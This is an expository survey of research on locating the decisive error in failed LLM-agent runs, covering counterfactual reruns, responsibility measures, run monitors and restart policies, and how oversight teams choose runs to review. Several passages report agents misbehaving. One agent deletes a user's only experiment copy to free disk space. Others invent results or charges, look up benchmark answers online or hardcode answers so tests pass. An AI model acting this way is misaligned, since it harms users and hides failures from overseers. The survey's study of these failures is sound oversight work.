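The reply is strongest when the agent always makes the same error. V is already low before the step because it reflects the coming error, so it doesn't drop when the agent makes it. Yet correcting the step would raise the agent's chance of success from 10% to 70%, which makes it a decisive error by the definition annotators usually follow. The curve of prefix values is flat at this step, just as it would be if the step did not matter.

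This may be common. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) took failed solutions and had the model retry several times from the step just before the first error. In just over 20% of the solutions, at least one new attempt reached the right answer. In the rest, every new attempt failed, even though it started before any visible error. The model may have kept making the same error, or the problem may have been too hard for it.

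The reply is weaker for this study when the agent repaired the error or had already lost, because the judges were told to find an error that contributed to the failure. Such a label can still be useful. A developer may want to know that the agent misread a file even if it noticed in time, since a different agent might not notice. The GPT-6 judges' flags on successful runs can be useful for the same reason, as some of those runs may contain real mistakes that the agent later corrected.

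Comparing the step with a different action would separate these cases. When He and colleagues find that the agent always does the same thing at some point, they carry out another action in the real environment and let the agent continue from there. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay both the chosen action and an alternative from the same saved state, and credit the decision with the difference in final score. That credit depends on the alternative, so a poor search looks valuable when compared with a useless one but harmful when compared with a good one.

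*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison to train coding agents, but skips steps where the agent is nearly certain what to do, since it would rarely choose anything else. This saves effort in training, but those steps matter most for testing annotators' labels, because an error the agent always makes does not change V. A fair test would replace each labelled step, and other steps in the same run, with correct ones and measure whether the agent's chance of success rises most when the labelled step is replaced.

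## Does one early error usually decide the outcome?

Most methods for failure attribution look for a single early mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, for example, describe runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which "only one early decision introduces the error" behind the failure. But in 30 of the 47 failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the chance of success fell gradually, which casts doubt on this approach. Other studies support a weaker claim. An early error often starts the trouble, but the agent can usually still complete the task for some time afterwards, and some agents fail even though they could have completed it at any point in the run.

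### How one false belief can spoil a run

Agents build on their own earlier work, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent took the empty output to mean success. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. Nothing revealed the mistake until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that it was not in one. Nearly everything it did in between would have been sensible if the belief from step 2 had been true.

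Many of the 1,184 failed command-line runs in the study followed this pattern. According to the annotators, in half of the runs the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and had passed the last chance of recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%.

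This evidence is partly circular. The annotators had to name one decisive error in every failed run, and they knew how the run ended when they chose it. The study therefore shows that people trace failures to early errors, but not that those errors decided the outcome.

### Agents often recover

The same study includes 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them (about 433) the agent recovered from at least one error. If we count these together with the 1,184 failed runs, about 27% of the runs with an error succeeded. Some of the errors in successful runs may have been milder, but an early error does not guarantee failure.

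In the failed runs, 60.9% of the decisive errors left at least one step in which the agent could still have recovered, and 20% left more than ten. In the other 39%, the annotators thought the agent could no longer recover after the error. These judgements are uncertain because nobody tested whether recovery was still possible.

A visible error signal appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to a signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap is built into the comparison, since an agent that recovers has usually responded to something. Still, the gap suggests that many failures required a second mistake, ignoring the evidence of the first.

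In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed that something had gone wrong but spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts.

### Errors that stay hidden

Recovery is harder when nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 619 failed runs by six models that operate a desktop computer. Errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the last step. In one run, an agent reviewing someone's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and invented charges instead. It then put the false figures in a saved memo and, about 50 steps later, in a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

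To measure recovery, the researchers restored each run to its state some number of steps after the error. They then let the same agent continue once, without telling it that anything was wrong. The table shows how often the three strongest models completed the task.

| Steps since the error | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 29.4% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 25.8% | 12.8% |
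| 10 | 21.4% | 21.7% | 10.3% |
| 15 | 14.3% | 18.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0% | 18.2% | 6.3% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and Hu and colleagues attribute the zeros at 25 steps largely to losing the screenshot that showed the error. The evidence for a sudden collapse in these three models is weak because the published totals imply only seven restored states for Claude Opus 4.8 at 25 steps, about ten for Kimi-K3, and five for GPT 5.5 at 20 and 25 steps combined. There is more data for the gradual decline over the first 15 steps.

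The error had not always settled the outcome, since the models recovered more often when given hints about it. Across all delays, the three models recovered from 18.0% of the states without help, 24.3% when told that an earlier error existed, and 36.8% when also told its location and type. In the additional cases, the agent could repair the damage but had not found its source on its own. Even with the most detailed hint, the models failed in more than 60% of the states, so locating the error was often not enough.

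Because the researchers first repaired any unrelated earlier slips, each run contained only one root cause, so we can't tell from their results how often a failure has several causes. They also did not let the agents continue from just before the error, so we don't know how much of the low recovery rate was due to the error and how much to the difficulty of the task.

### Continuing from an error or undoing it

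Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, made that missing comparison on competition maths problems. They took 200 points at which a small model had made an error. From each one, a larger model either continued with the error in place or undid it and tried again, with the same remaining budget. The researchers sorted the points by how often each approach succeeded:

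| Class | Continuing succeeds | Undoing the error succeeds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | At least 50% | Any rate | 65 |
| Irreversible but avoidable | At most 25% | At least 50% | 34 |
| Ambiguous | All other combinations | | 101 |

About two thirds of the 99 clear cases were recoverable. In these, continuing succeeded more often than undoing the error, by an average of 18.5 percentage points, so the work done so far may have been worth keeping. In the 34 irreversible cases, every continuation failed and every fresh attempt succeeded. The thresholds guarantee some difference in that direction, but such a clean split suggests that the researchers made very few attempts from each point.

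The ambiguous class includes points where neither approach worked well. The error may have made no difference there, because the model would probably have failed anyway. "Irreversible" means only that this larger, stronger model did not recover within its budget. The small model that made the error would probably have recovered less often.

### Failures without a fatal step

Naagarajan and Streif can avoid such estimates because the customer-service tasks they study have an exact test. They replay each failed run on a fresh database and look for a step after which making the correct changes no longer produces the target state. This is close to looking up each position of a chess endgame in a tablebase.

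Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained such a fatal step. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In the other 530 runs, the agent stopped while the correct changes would still have worked. One agent, asked to change a flight reservation, looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the change.

An agent that stops short may still have made mistakes earlier. In another run, the agent tried to exchange an order using an order number it had invented. The database rejected the request, and the agent soon gave up. Annotators could reasonably label the invented order number as the decisive error, although the agent could still have completed the task with perfect play. In a separate set of 144 failures, 82 included an attempt to change the database with wrong content. At least 43 of those attempts cannot have been fatal, because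 the researchers found only 39 fatal steps in the larger collection that includes this set.

The share of failures with a fatal step varies greatly between agents and tasks:

| Tasks | Agent | Failed runs tested | With a fatal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Llama 3.1 8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| Retail | Llama 3.1 8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| Airline | Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 25.6% |
| Airline | Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 14.8% |
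| Airline | Mistral 24B | 30 | 0% |
| Retail, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Telecom, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Software repair | CoderForge 32B | 198 | 7.6% |

The headline figure of 66 in 596 does not describe agents in general. It comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs. GPT-4.1's failures usually did contain a fatal step. This may be because a stronger agent gives up less readily and makes more changes, some of them harmful, but the two models were also tested on different benchmarks.

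The share of failures that count as unrecoverable depends as much on the definition of "unrecoverable" as on the agent. For the software tasks, Naagarajan and Streif applied the reference repair after each step and reran the tests, and 7.6% of the failures counted as unrecoverable. When they checked only whether the reference patch could still be applied to the edited files, the share was 52.4%. An agent can prevent the patch from applying by rewriting the lines it refers to, even if the bug can still be fixed.

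Fatal steps were not especially early either. In the 38 verified cases analysed by position, the fatal step came 42% of the way through the run on average, while labelled errors in coding runs tend to come in the first quarter. The two figures come from different tasks, but we should expect fatal steps to come later than labelled errors, since a misunderstanding usually comes before the action that does permanent damage.

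### Always naming the last step

When a run has no fatal step, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, is therefore correct for 67% of the Llama 70B airline runs, 88% of the Llama 8B airline runs and 96% of the Llama 8B retail runs. On all three sets, this rule beat every method the researchers tried, including GPT-4o as a judge.

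Among the 38 failures with a verified fatal step, the advantage disappeared. The best of three fixed rules (always first, always middle or always last) was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guesses. Random guesses did so well because many of the runs had only a few steps. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 29% to 61%, because there are so few cases, but the result gives no sign that position alone helps.

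The high scores of 67% to 96% depend on the researchers' own labelling convention. On the long Who&When runs, where experts chose the labels, always naming the last step is right only 12% of the time. But on the short runs, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, slightly better than the best result in the original Who&When paper.

The convention also affects a judge's score. Mistral Small, an open model, matched 41% of the labels on the Llama 8B airline runs. It matched 85% when the researchers told it that if an agent gives up, the decisive step is where it gives up. The same instruction raised its score on the 70B runs from 5% to 31%, so much of its apparent error came from using a different definition of "decisive".

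### Two errors, or none

Asking which single step made a run fail may be a mistake, even with perfect information about the run. The simplest counterfactual test corrects one step, lets the run continue from there, and checks whether it succeeds. This test gives odd answers in three situations.

**Each error is enough to cause the failure by itself.** Suppose an agent has to book a hotel in Lyon and a flight on Monday, and it can't get refunds or afford to rebook either. At step 3 it books a hotel in the wrong city, and at step 7 it books a flight on the wrong day. Correcting either error alone still leaves the other booking wrong, so by the simple test, neither error caused the failure.

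**A failure can require two errors.** An agent deletes a backup at step 3 to free some space, then overwrites the original file with a damaged version at step 7. Correcting either step saves the run, because the agent would either restore the file from the backup or never damage it. Both steps therefore pass the test for a decisive mistake, and labeling only the earliest would blame the failure on the deletion alone.

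An agent can fail by leaving something out. For example, an agent might have to refund an order and confirm the refund by email. It issues the refund at step 3, rereads the order at steps 4 and 5, and ends the run at step 6 without sending the email. Sending it at step 4, 5 or 6 would have completed the task, so all three steps pass the test, even though the earliest, step 4, is a harmless rereading of the order.

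In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a graded measure for such cases. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given event. The event's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

If it is not a cause under any such change, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is critical, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before a given vote became critical, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

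The table compares this measure with the simple test and the best-play standard.

| Situation | Simple test | Best-play value falls at | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hotel, wrong flight | Neither step | Step 3 | 1/2 each |
| Deleted backup, overwritten file | Both steps | Step 7 | 1 each |
| Missing email | Steps 4, 5 and 6 | Step 6, when the run ends | 1 each |

By the best-play standard, the wrong flight makes no difference because the task was already lost, like a blunder in a lost chess position. The graded measure gives the two bookings equal weight and reflects that either one would have been enough to lose the task. It still doesn't show whether deleting the backup or overwriting the file was decisive, and it can't tie the missing email to a single moment. Its degrees also can't be read as shares of a total, since they add up to 1 for the bookings, 2 for the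 backup and 3 for the email.

Prefix value does separate the two steps in the backup example, but the result depends on the agent's habits. Suppose the agent rarely deletes backups and always restores a damaged file when it can. If it damages originals 80% of the time, deleting the backup lowers its chance of success from nearly 100% to 20%, so most of the loss comes at step 3. If it damages them only 5% of the time, nearly all the loss comes at step 7.

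Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an agent that deletes a backup when it sees a 5% risk of damaging the original has a degree of blame of 0.05. If a note it should have read warned that the original was about to be replaced, we may prefer to calculate blame from what the agent should have known.

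### When a correction changes later decisions

The simple test has a further problem with agents, because their later actions depend on what has already happened. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) illustrate this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a victim's water. He uses the first and the victim dies, but he would otherwise have used the second. Preventing only the first poisoning wouldn't save the victim, so the first poisoning fails the simple test.

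To save the victim, we have to change both decisions. The simple test therefore identifies poisoning the water at the first opportunity and not poisoning it at the second as a pair of causes, which is strange because the second decision did no harm. To avoid this, Triantafyllou and colleagues count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the corrected version of events. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have found clean water at his second opportunity, so they treat that decision as a background condition. The cause is the first poisoning, provided that he does not poison the water later.

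A coding agent can behave the same way. Suppose it edits the wrong class at step 5, and would make the same edit at step 6 if someone prevented the first one. A rerun with only step 5 corrected still fails, and the agent's success rate need not drop at step 5. Under the new definition, the edit at step 5 is still the cause.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, because one other decision also has to change for the outcome to change. His degree would be 1 if he had planned to use only the first opportunity, so by this measure, being determined to try again reduces his responsibility. The methods proposed by Triantafyllou and colleagues give him a degree of 1 either way, because they don't count changes to the same agent's other decisions.

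Keeping later steps as recorded would also make the first poisoning a cause, since the assassin did not poison the water again. But that approach can blame someone who had no influence on the outcome. In another of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed, the bodyguard's action counts as a cause, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water. The new definition names only the assassin's action as a cause.

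The researchers compared the definitions on a card game in which the players took 12 actions in total. Under an established definition, most games had at least 13 causes of the outcome, because a cause can be a combination of actions. Correcting for the two problems above changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method.

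Applying this to a long agent run would take a lot of computation. A run of 60 steps contains 1,770 pairs of steps, and testing each pair with 16 continuations would take 28,320 in total. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to look for causes more efficiently. The definitions also require a model of how the same run would have continued after a different action. When an agent chooses partly at random, reruns show how often it would have succeeded, but not what would have happened in that particular run.

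### Several labels per run

Researchers who label a single decisive error know that several steps may qualify. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) picks the earliest one because the benchmark's annotators did. Deng and colleagues instead have their judge compare how directly each candidate explains the failure. *DCFA* (2026) argues for searching for one decisive error because it is the most useful point at which to repair a failed run.

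That defence works when correcting one error is enough. In the booking example, the agent would still fail the task after a developer fixed the labelled error. Runs with multiple errors are also common. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a benchmark whose annotators marked every error they found, 81.1% of the 143 runs contained more than one, with an average of four.

Agents repair many of their mistakes, so not every error in a failed run helps cause the failure. The data from Qi and colleagues are more informative here because their annotators tracked what became of each error. Roughly two errors per run persisted to the end besides the decisive one. Some of them may have been enough to cause failure by themselves, but nobody tested this by correcting them one at a time.

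Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, analysed 291 failed attempts by AI systems to exploit known security flaws in test machines. They sorted the causes of failure into nine categories and allowed a run to belong to more than one. Their labels identify weaknesses to fix, such as poor verification, but not the steps at which a run could have been saved.

For that purpose, annotators could list every unrepaired error and record whether correcting it alone would have been enough. Both bookings would get a "no", so a developer would know to fix both. The deleted backup and the overwritten file would each get a "yes", since preventing either would have been enough. For the missing email, annotators could give the range of steps in which the agent should have sent it. They would still have to judge what would have happened after each correction, which is where annotators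 already disagree most. But they would no longer have to choose one step when several errors contributed.

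## What locating the mistake gives to people who oversee agents

Someone who oversees an agent may have to decide whether to stop a run, what to change in the system afterwards, who is responsible for damage, or which of a thousand finished runs to read. These decisions need different evidence, and some can be made without identifying a decisive step.

| Decision | What the overseer needs to know | Suitable standard |
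|---|---|---|
| Stop or restart a run | Would a new attempt do better than carrying on? | Prefix value, compared with the value of a restart |
| Repair the system | Would a change make this failure rarer? | Reruns with and without the change |
| Assign responsibility | Who could have prevented the harm, given what they knew? | Blame in light of the information available, and a best-play value that counts the harm |
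| Choose runs to read | Which runs probably contain something serious? | A ranking of whole runs |

### Stopping a run in progress

A low chance of success is not enough reason to stop a run, because a new attempt may do no better. Shen and colleagues found restart points that roughly doubled an agent's chance of success. But they needed hundreds of continuations per run and already knew the runs had failed, whereas a live monitor has to judge a single unfinished run.

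In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model to do this for software repair. The model reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates whether the run will fail. Its training data included each run's final result and the share of originally failing tests that the unfinished code already passed. The researchers tested it on 100 tasks, with five runs of each.

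The alarm threshold was set by the false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs that the monitor would stop. At a target rate of 5%, stopping the flagged runs cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% across four agents. The largest reduction, 20.4%, was for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 11.4% for the same agent under a rule based only on run length.

Stopping runs saves money but solves no additional tasks. To see whether restarts would, the researchers raised the target to 25% and compared two kinds. A cold restart begins again from nothing. The other kind gives the new attempt the code changes from the stopped run, which it can inspect, apply or ignore, but none of the earlier reasoning. For Qwen3.6-27B, the published percentages correspond to these counts among 500 runs:

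| | Cold restart | Restart with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Successful runs lost | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Success rate (66.6% without restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Additional tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Cold restarts lost almost as many successful runs as they rescued failing ones. Keeping the edits rescued ten more failing runs than cold restarts did and lost fifteen fewer successful ones, so most of its advantage came from limiting the damage from false alarms. Keeping the edits also cost considerably more.

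Monitors of this kind may mainly recognise difficult tasks. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and agent software. They paired successful and failed attempts at the same task and checked how often a monitor gave the successful one the higher score. After 20,000 tokens, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although most of the agents had run tests by then. On the largest set of runs, the figure rose to 56% after 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the runs were still going at that point.

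A predictor based only on how often the agent solves each task ranked successful runs above failed ones 97% of the time across all tasks, but it cannot distinguish two attempts at the same task. A monitor can therefore score very well without detecting anything that went wrong in a run.

Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated cold restarts after 20,000 tokens, with one token limit covering both attempts combined. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the original run continue either solved more tasks without using more tokens or solved as many with fewer. Seven of the other eight settings were ties. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7%.

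The difference in token budgets helps reconcile the two studies. In the first, the new attempt got a fresh budget, so total token use rose. In the second, it had only 55,000 of the 75,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again. The first study also pooled different tasks, so its results don't show how well the monitor separates two attempts at one task. The agent's recent steps help the monitor, but much of its signal comes from the rest of its input. When Wang and colleagues removed those steps, the monitor still caught 44.9% of failing runs at a 15% false-alarm target, compared with 58.1% for the full version.

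A monitor can also learn the wrong thing from labels made in hindsight. Suppose an annotator blames step 12, where the agent trusted a data file, because step 40 revealed that the file was out of date. During the run, step 12 looks like any ordinary file read, so a monitor trained to flag it will raise many false alarms.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs with human labels, built to try to avoid this. A step counts as a mistake only if the agent made a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. Merely reading something doesn't count. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run and agreed fairly well on its location (kappa 0.73). Such labels suit a live monitor better, though a mistake the agent would soon repair is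 still no reason to stop the run.

### Is there still time to act?

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this with simulated robot arms, whose exact state a computer can restore. These robots are not language-model agents, but the same question arises for both. The researchers simulated 128,340 continuations from saved points along each run. In some, the robot carried on; in others, it first performed a fixed recovery movement, such as releasing its grip and pulling back.

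Of 66 failed runs by one robot model, 14 included a point from which the robot had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it simply carried on. Allowing the recovery movement as well raised that number to 34. Whether it is too late to save a run therefore depends on what the overseer can do, as well as on the state of the run. In a weakened version of the same model, however, the movement reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

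In cases where the robot could have recovered by carrying on, every monitor tested raised more than half of its alarms after the last point at which that would have worked. But for one of the robot models, alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of these cases, because the opportunity to recover often ended early.

The researchers also calculated how many false alarms an overseer can afford if each alarm leads to a reset and a new attempt. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, S the cost saved by stopping a failing run, and K the additional cost of a false alarm. Stopping runs pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

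p / (1 − p) × d × S / K

They used one reset as the unit and assumed that a typical successful run equals a tenth of a reset. For the robot model with 66 failures, p is 13.7%, so p / (1 − p) is 0.159. An ideal monitor detects every failure immediately, which saves the full 220 steps, or 0.227 resets. A false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.30 resets, counting the reset itself and the new attempt. The limit is therefore 0.159 × 0.227 / 1.30, or 2.8%.

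A real monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress detected 88% of the failures, but only after 133 steps on average. With that performance, the false-alarm limit falls to 1.0%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Stopping runs when it raised an alarm cost more than never intervening, even when the researchers made a reset five times cheaper relative to a run. Restarting a coding agent in a test environment costs much less than resetting a robot, so the limit there should be higher. By the same formula, though, a monitor for a mostly successful agent still needs a very low false-alarm rate. If only 1% of runs fail, p / (1 − p) is about 0.01, and the limit falls to roughly a sixteenth of what it was.

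An overseer may also want to stop a run that is likely to succeed, because the chance of success doesn't matter if the agent is about to do something harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring access, the company added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more visibility and control.

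### Changing the suspected cause

A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know what would happen if it acted differently at the suspected step. A value drop can't show this, because an error that the agent always makes causes no drop. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, make the change and rerun the task. They work with teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans and gives instructions to the others:

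1. A language model divides the failed run into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. It names a suspected step in each attempt and explains its suspicion.
3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step.
4. The team continues three times from a saved copy of the state just before the change.

The researchers consider the suspicion validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. They consider it refuted if the agents mostly carry out the change but make little or no progress. If the agents do not carry it out, the test is usually inconclusive.

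| Tasks | Changes | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

The changes turned 17.6% of the attempts into successes on both Who&When sets, 27.5% on the easier questions, and 49.0% on a separate set of maths problems. On a question about train times, the model had decided that the browsing agent could not find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When the agent was told to open the file, it did so, but the team failed again, which refuted the diagnosis. Someone who had only read the diagnosis might have spent time improving the file search.

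The inconclusive cases were useful too. Several failed because the browsing agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not process PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, the method could solve three cases it had been unable to test. These fixes also help with future tasks, while a rewritten instruction corrects only one past run.

### Why a repair can work when the label is doubtful

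Ma and colleagues also reviewed the human labels for 29 of the Who&When runs and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In five, it was unclear whether the agent that gave an instruction or the one that received it was at fault. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered clear but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

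A change at a suspected step can rescue a run even when experts can't agree which step was decisive, mainly because several different changes can each be enough. In one run, the team looked for a web page first by scrolling and later by using a calendar. Better instructions in either attempt might have led to the page, so a successful repair shows one way to save the run but doesn't rule out others. A rewritten instruction may also contain advice that would have helped at many points.

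Some failed runs would have succeeded on a second try without any change. *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a search agent, using 100 failed runs on text questions and 100 on questions about images. A stronger model read each run in full, chose a step, and wrote an alternative using only what the agent knew at that point. The agent then continued from either its original step or the alternative.

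| Continuing from | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| The original step | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-5's alternative | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's alternative | 9% | 23% |

Nearly half of the successes after Gemini's changes might have happened anyway. With 100 runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 9% could also be due to chance.

*DoVer* compares its changes with two methods that revise the work at the end of the run, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed cases. It does not compare its changes with unchanged reruns from the same steps. This matters most for the maths problems. The team had solved 91% of them at the first attempt, so some of its failures were probably bad luck. If a team has a 30% chance of success from some step without help, an irrelevant change there will pass the test of two successes in three runs about 22% of the time. If the chance is 10%,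 the change will pass about 3% of the time. Developers can correct for this by rerunning the unchanged version as many times as the changed one.

### Who is responsible for the damage?

In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, finished the project and passed the tests. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. Another agent in their collection invented a result instead of computing it, and the benchmark also scored that run as solved.

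Chess has no equivalent, because a move matters only through its effect on the result. Whether an agent's run contains a decisive mistake depends on what we include in the goal. If the goal is only to pass the tests, this run contains none, and the deletion probably raised the agent's chance of success by freeing disk space. If the goal also includes leaving the user's other work intact, the deletion changed the best-play value from success to failure. An investigator therefore has to define the harm before looking for the step that caused it.

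Locating that step does not settle who is responsible. Chockler and Halpern distinguish cause from blame. The deletion caused the loss, but blame depends on what someone could have known. If a file in the directory described the experiment, the agent or its developer deserves more blame. Someone also gave the agent permission to delete files outside the project, and someone kept the experiment without a backup. Those decisions came before the run, so even an accurate label will miss them, because it can point only to something the agent did.

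*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. It describes a database incident in which one failure could reach both the data and its backups, and notes that a warning in an agent's instructions does not remove its ability to do damage. The same principle applies to human reviewers, who have no control over an action if it goes ahead regardless of their objections.

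An investigator assigning fault needs the best-play value, which shows when the harm became unavoidable, and the record of permissions and available information, which shows who could have prevented it. The agent's prefix value is a poor guide to fault. If an agent deletes large directories whenever it runs out of space, doing so again barely changes its expected behaviour, but the habit doesn't excuse the deletion. Annotators apply such standards with only some consistency. Rahman and colleagues measured how well annotators agree on the agent's mistakes, but agreeing on mistakes is easier than agreeing on who is responsible for them.

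### Choosing which runs to read

A company with thousands of runs a day can read only a few of them. Starting with the failures would miss the deleted experiment. The company also can't read every run that contains an error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) found that on two sets of scientific tasks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they succeeded.

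Their project ran 21,730 agent attempts with models from 2025. For three of the nine benchmarks, they had a language model search 1,634 transcripts for specific behaviours, such as breaking an instruction or taking a shortcut. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Other agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the tests. On a flight-booking benchmark, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card.

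None of this was visible in the scores. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. By reading the logs, the researchers also found a fault in their experiment. One agent's instructions for the flight-booking tasks included examples from the test, so they had to discard its results after paying for the runs. In about 40% of the failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A reader who looks only for the agent's mistake could easily blame it for a broken environment.

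To check the search, the researchers read a sample of the transcripts that the model had flagged. This shows how often a flag was right but not how many cases the model missed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain serious harm, and a monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It flags 16 harmful runs and 49 harmless ones, so people can find most of the harmful runs by reading 65. The other 935 runs include four harmful ones. If people also read 100 of those 935 at random, they have only about a 36% chance of finding any of the four, so finding none is weak evidence that the monitor misses nothing.

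Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on human labels for the steps of coding and computer-use runs. Scout found the first mistake more often than the best of six much larger judges, which found it in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The researchers then had agents attempt each task several times and used Scout to choose one of the finished runs.

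| Tasks | One attempt | Best attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Biological data analysis (BixBench) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout was not trained on biological data analysis, so some of what it learned applies beyond its training tasks. The gains don't show that it identified the right step, because it only had to give better runs higher scores. Those scores are enough for choosing what to read. Scout's task is also easier than the one Srinivasan and colleagues gave their monitors, because Scout receives finished runs and not just their first 20,000 tokens.

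But the table measures only task success, and a verifier that predicts success well might rank the run with the deleted experiment among the best. A team that worries about harm should also rank runs by possible damage. It could read every run in which the agent deleted data, spent money or contacted someone, whatever the run's final score.

### Actions that nobody can replay

Most of the evidence for locating mistakes comes from tasks that researchers can restart from any step. Huo and colleagues note that current testing tools offer little support for restarting, and that agents' actions can have side effects on outside services. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for their reruns because the logs contained messages but not the state of each agent and its browser, so they had to run the tasks again and save the state at every step. Restarting can go wrong even in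 a simulator. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that their restored robots were receiving different camera input in some runs, and had to repeat those runs.

Better software only partly solves the problem for live actions. If an agent has emailed a customer, restoring its files does not undo the email. Rerunning that step would send a second email to someone who has already read the first, so the rerun would test a different situation. Stock prices and web pages also change between runs. Developers can let the agent continue in a copy of the system with simulated customers, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

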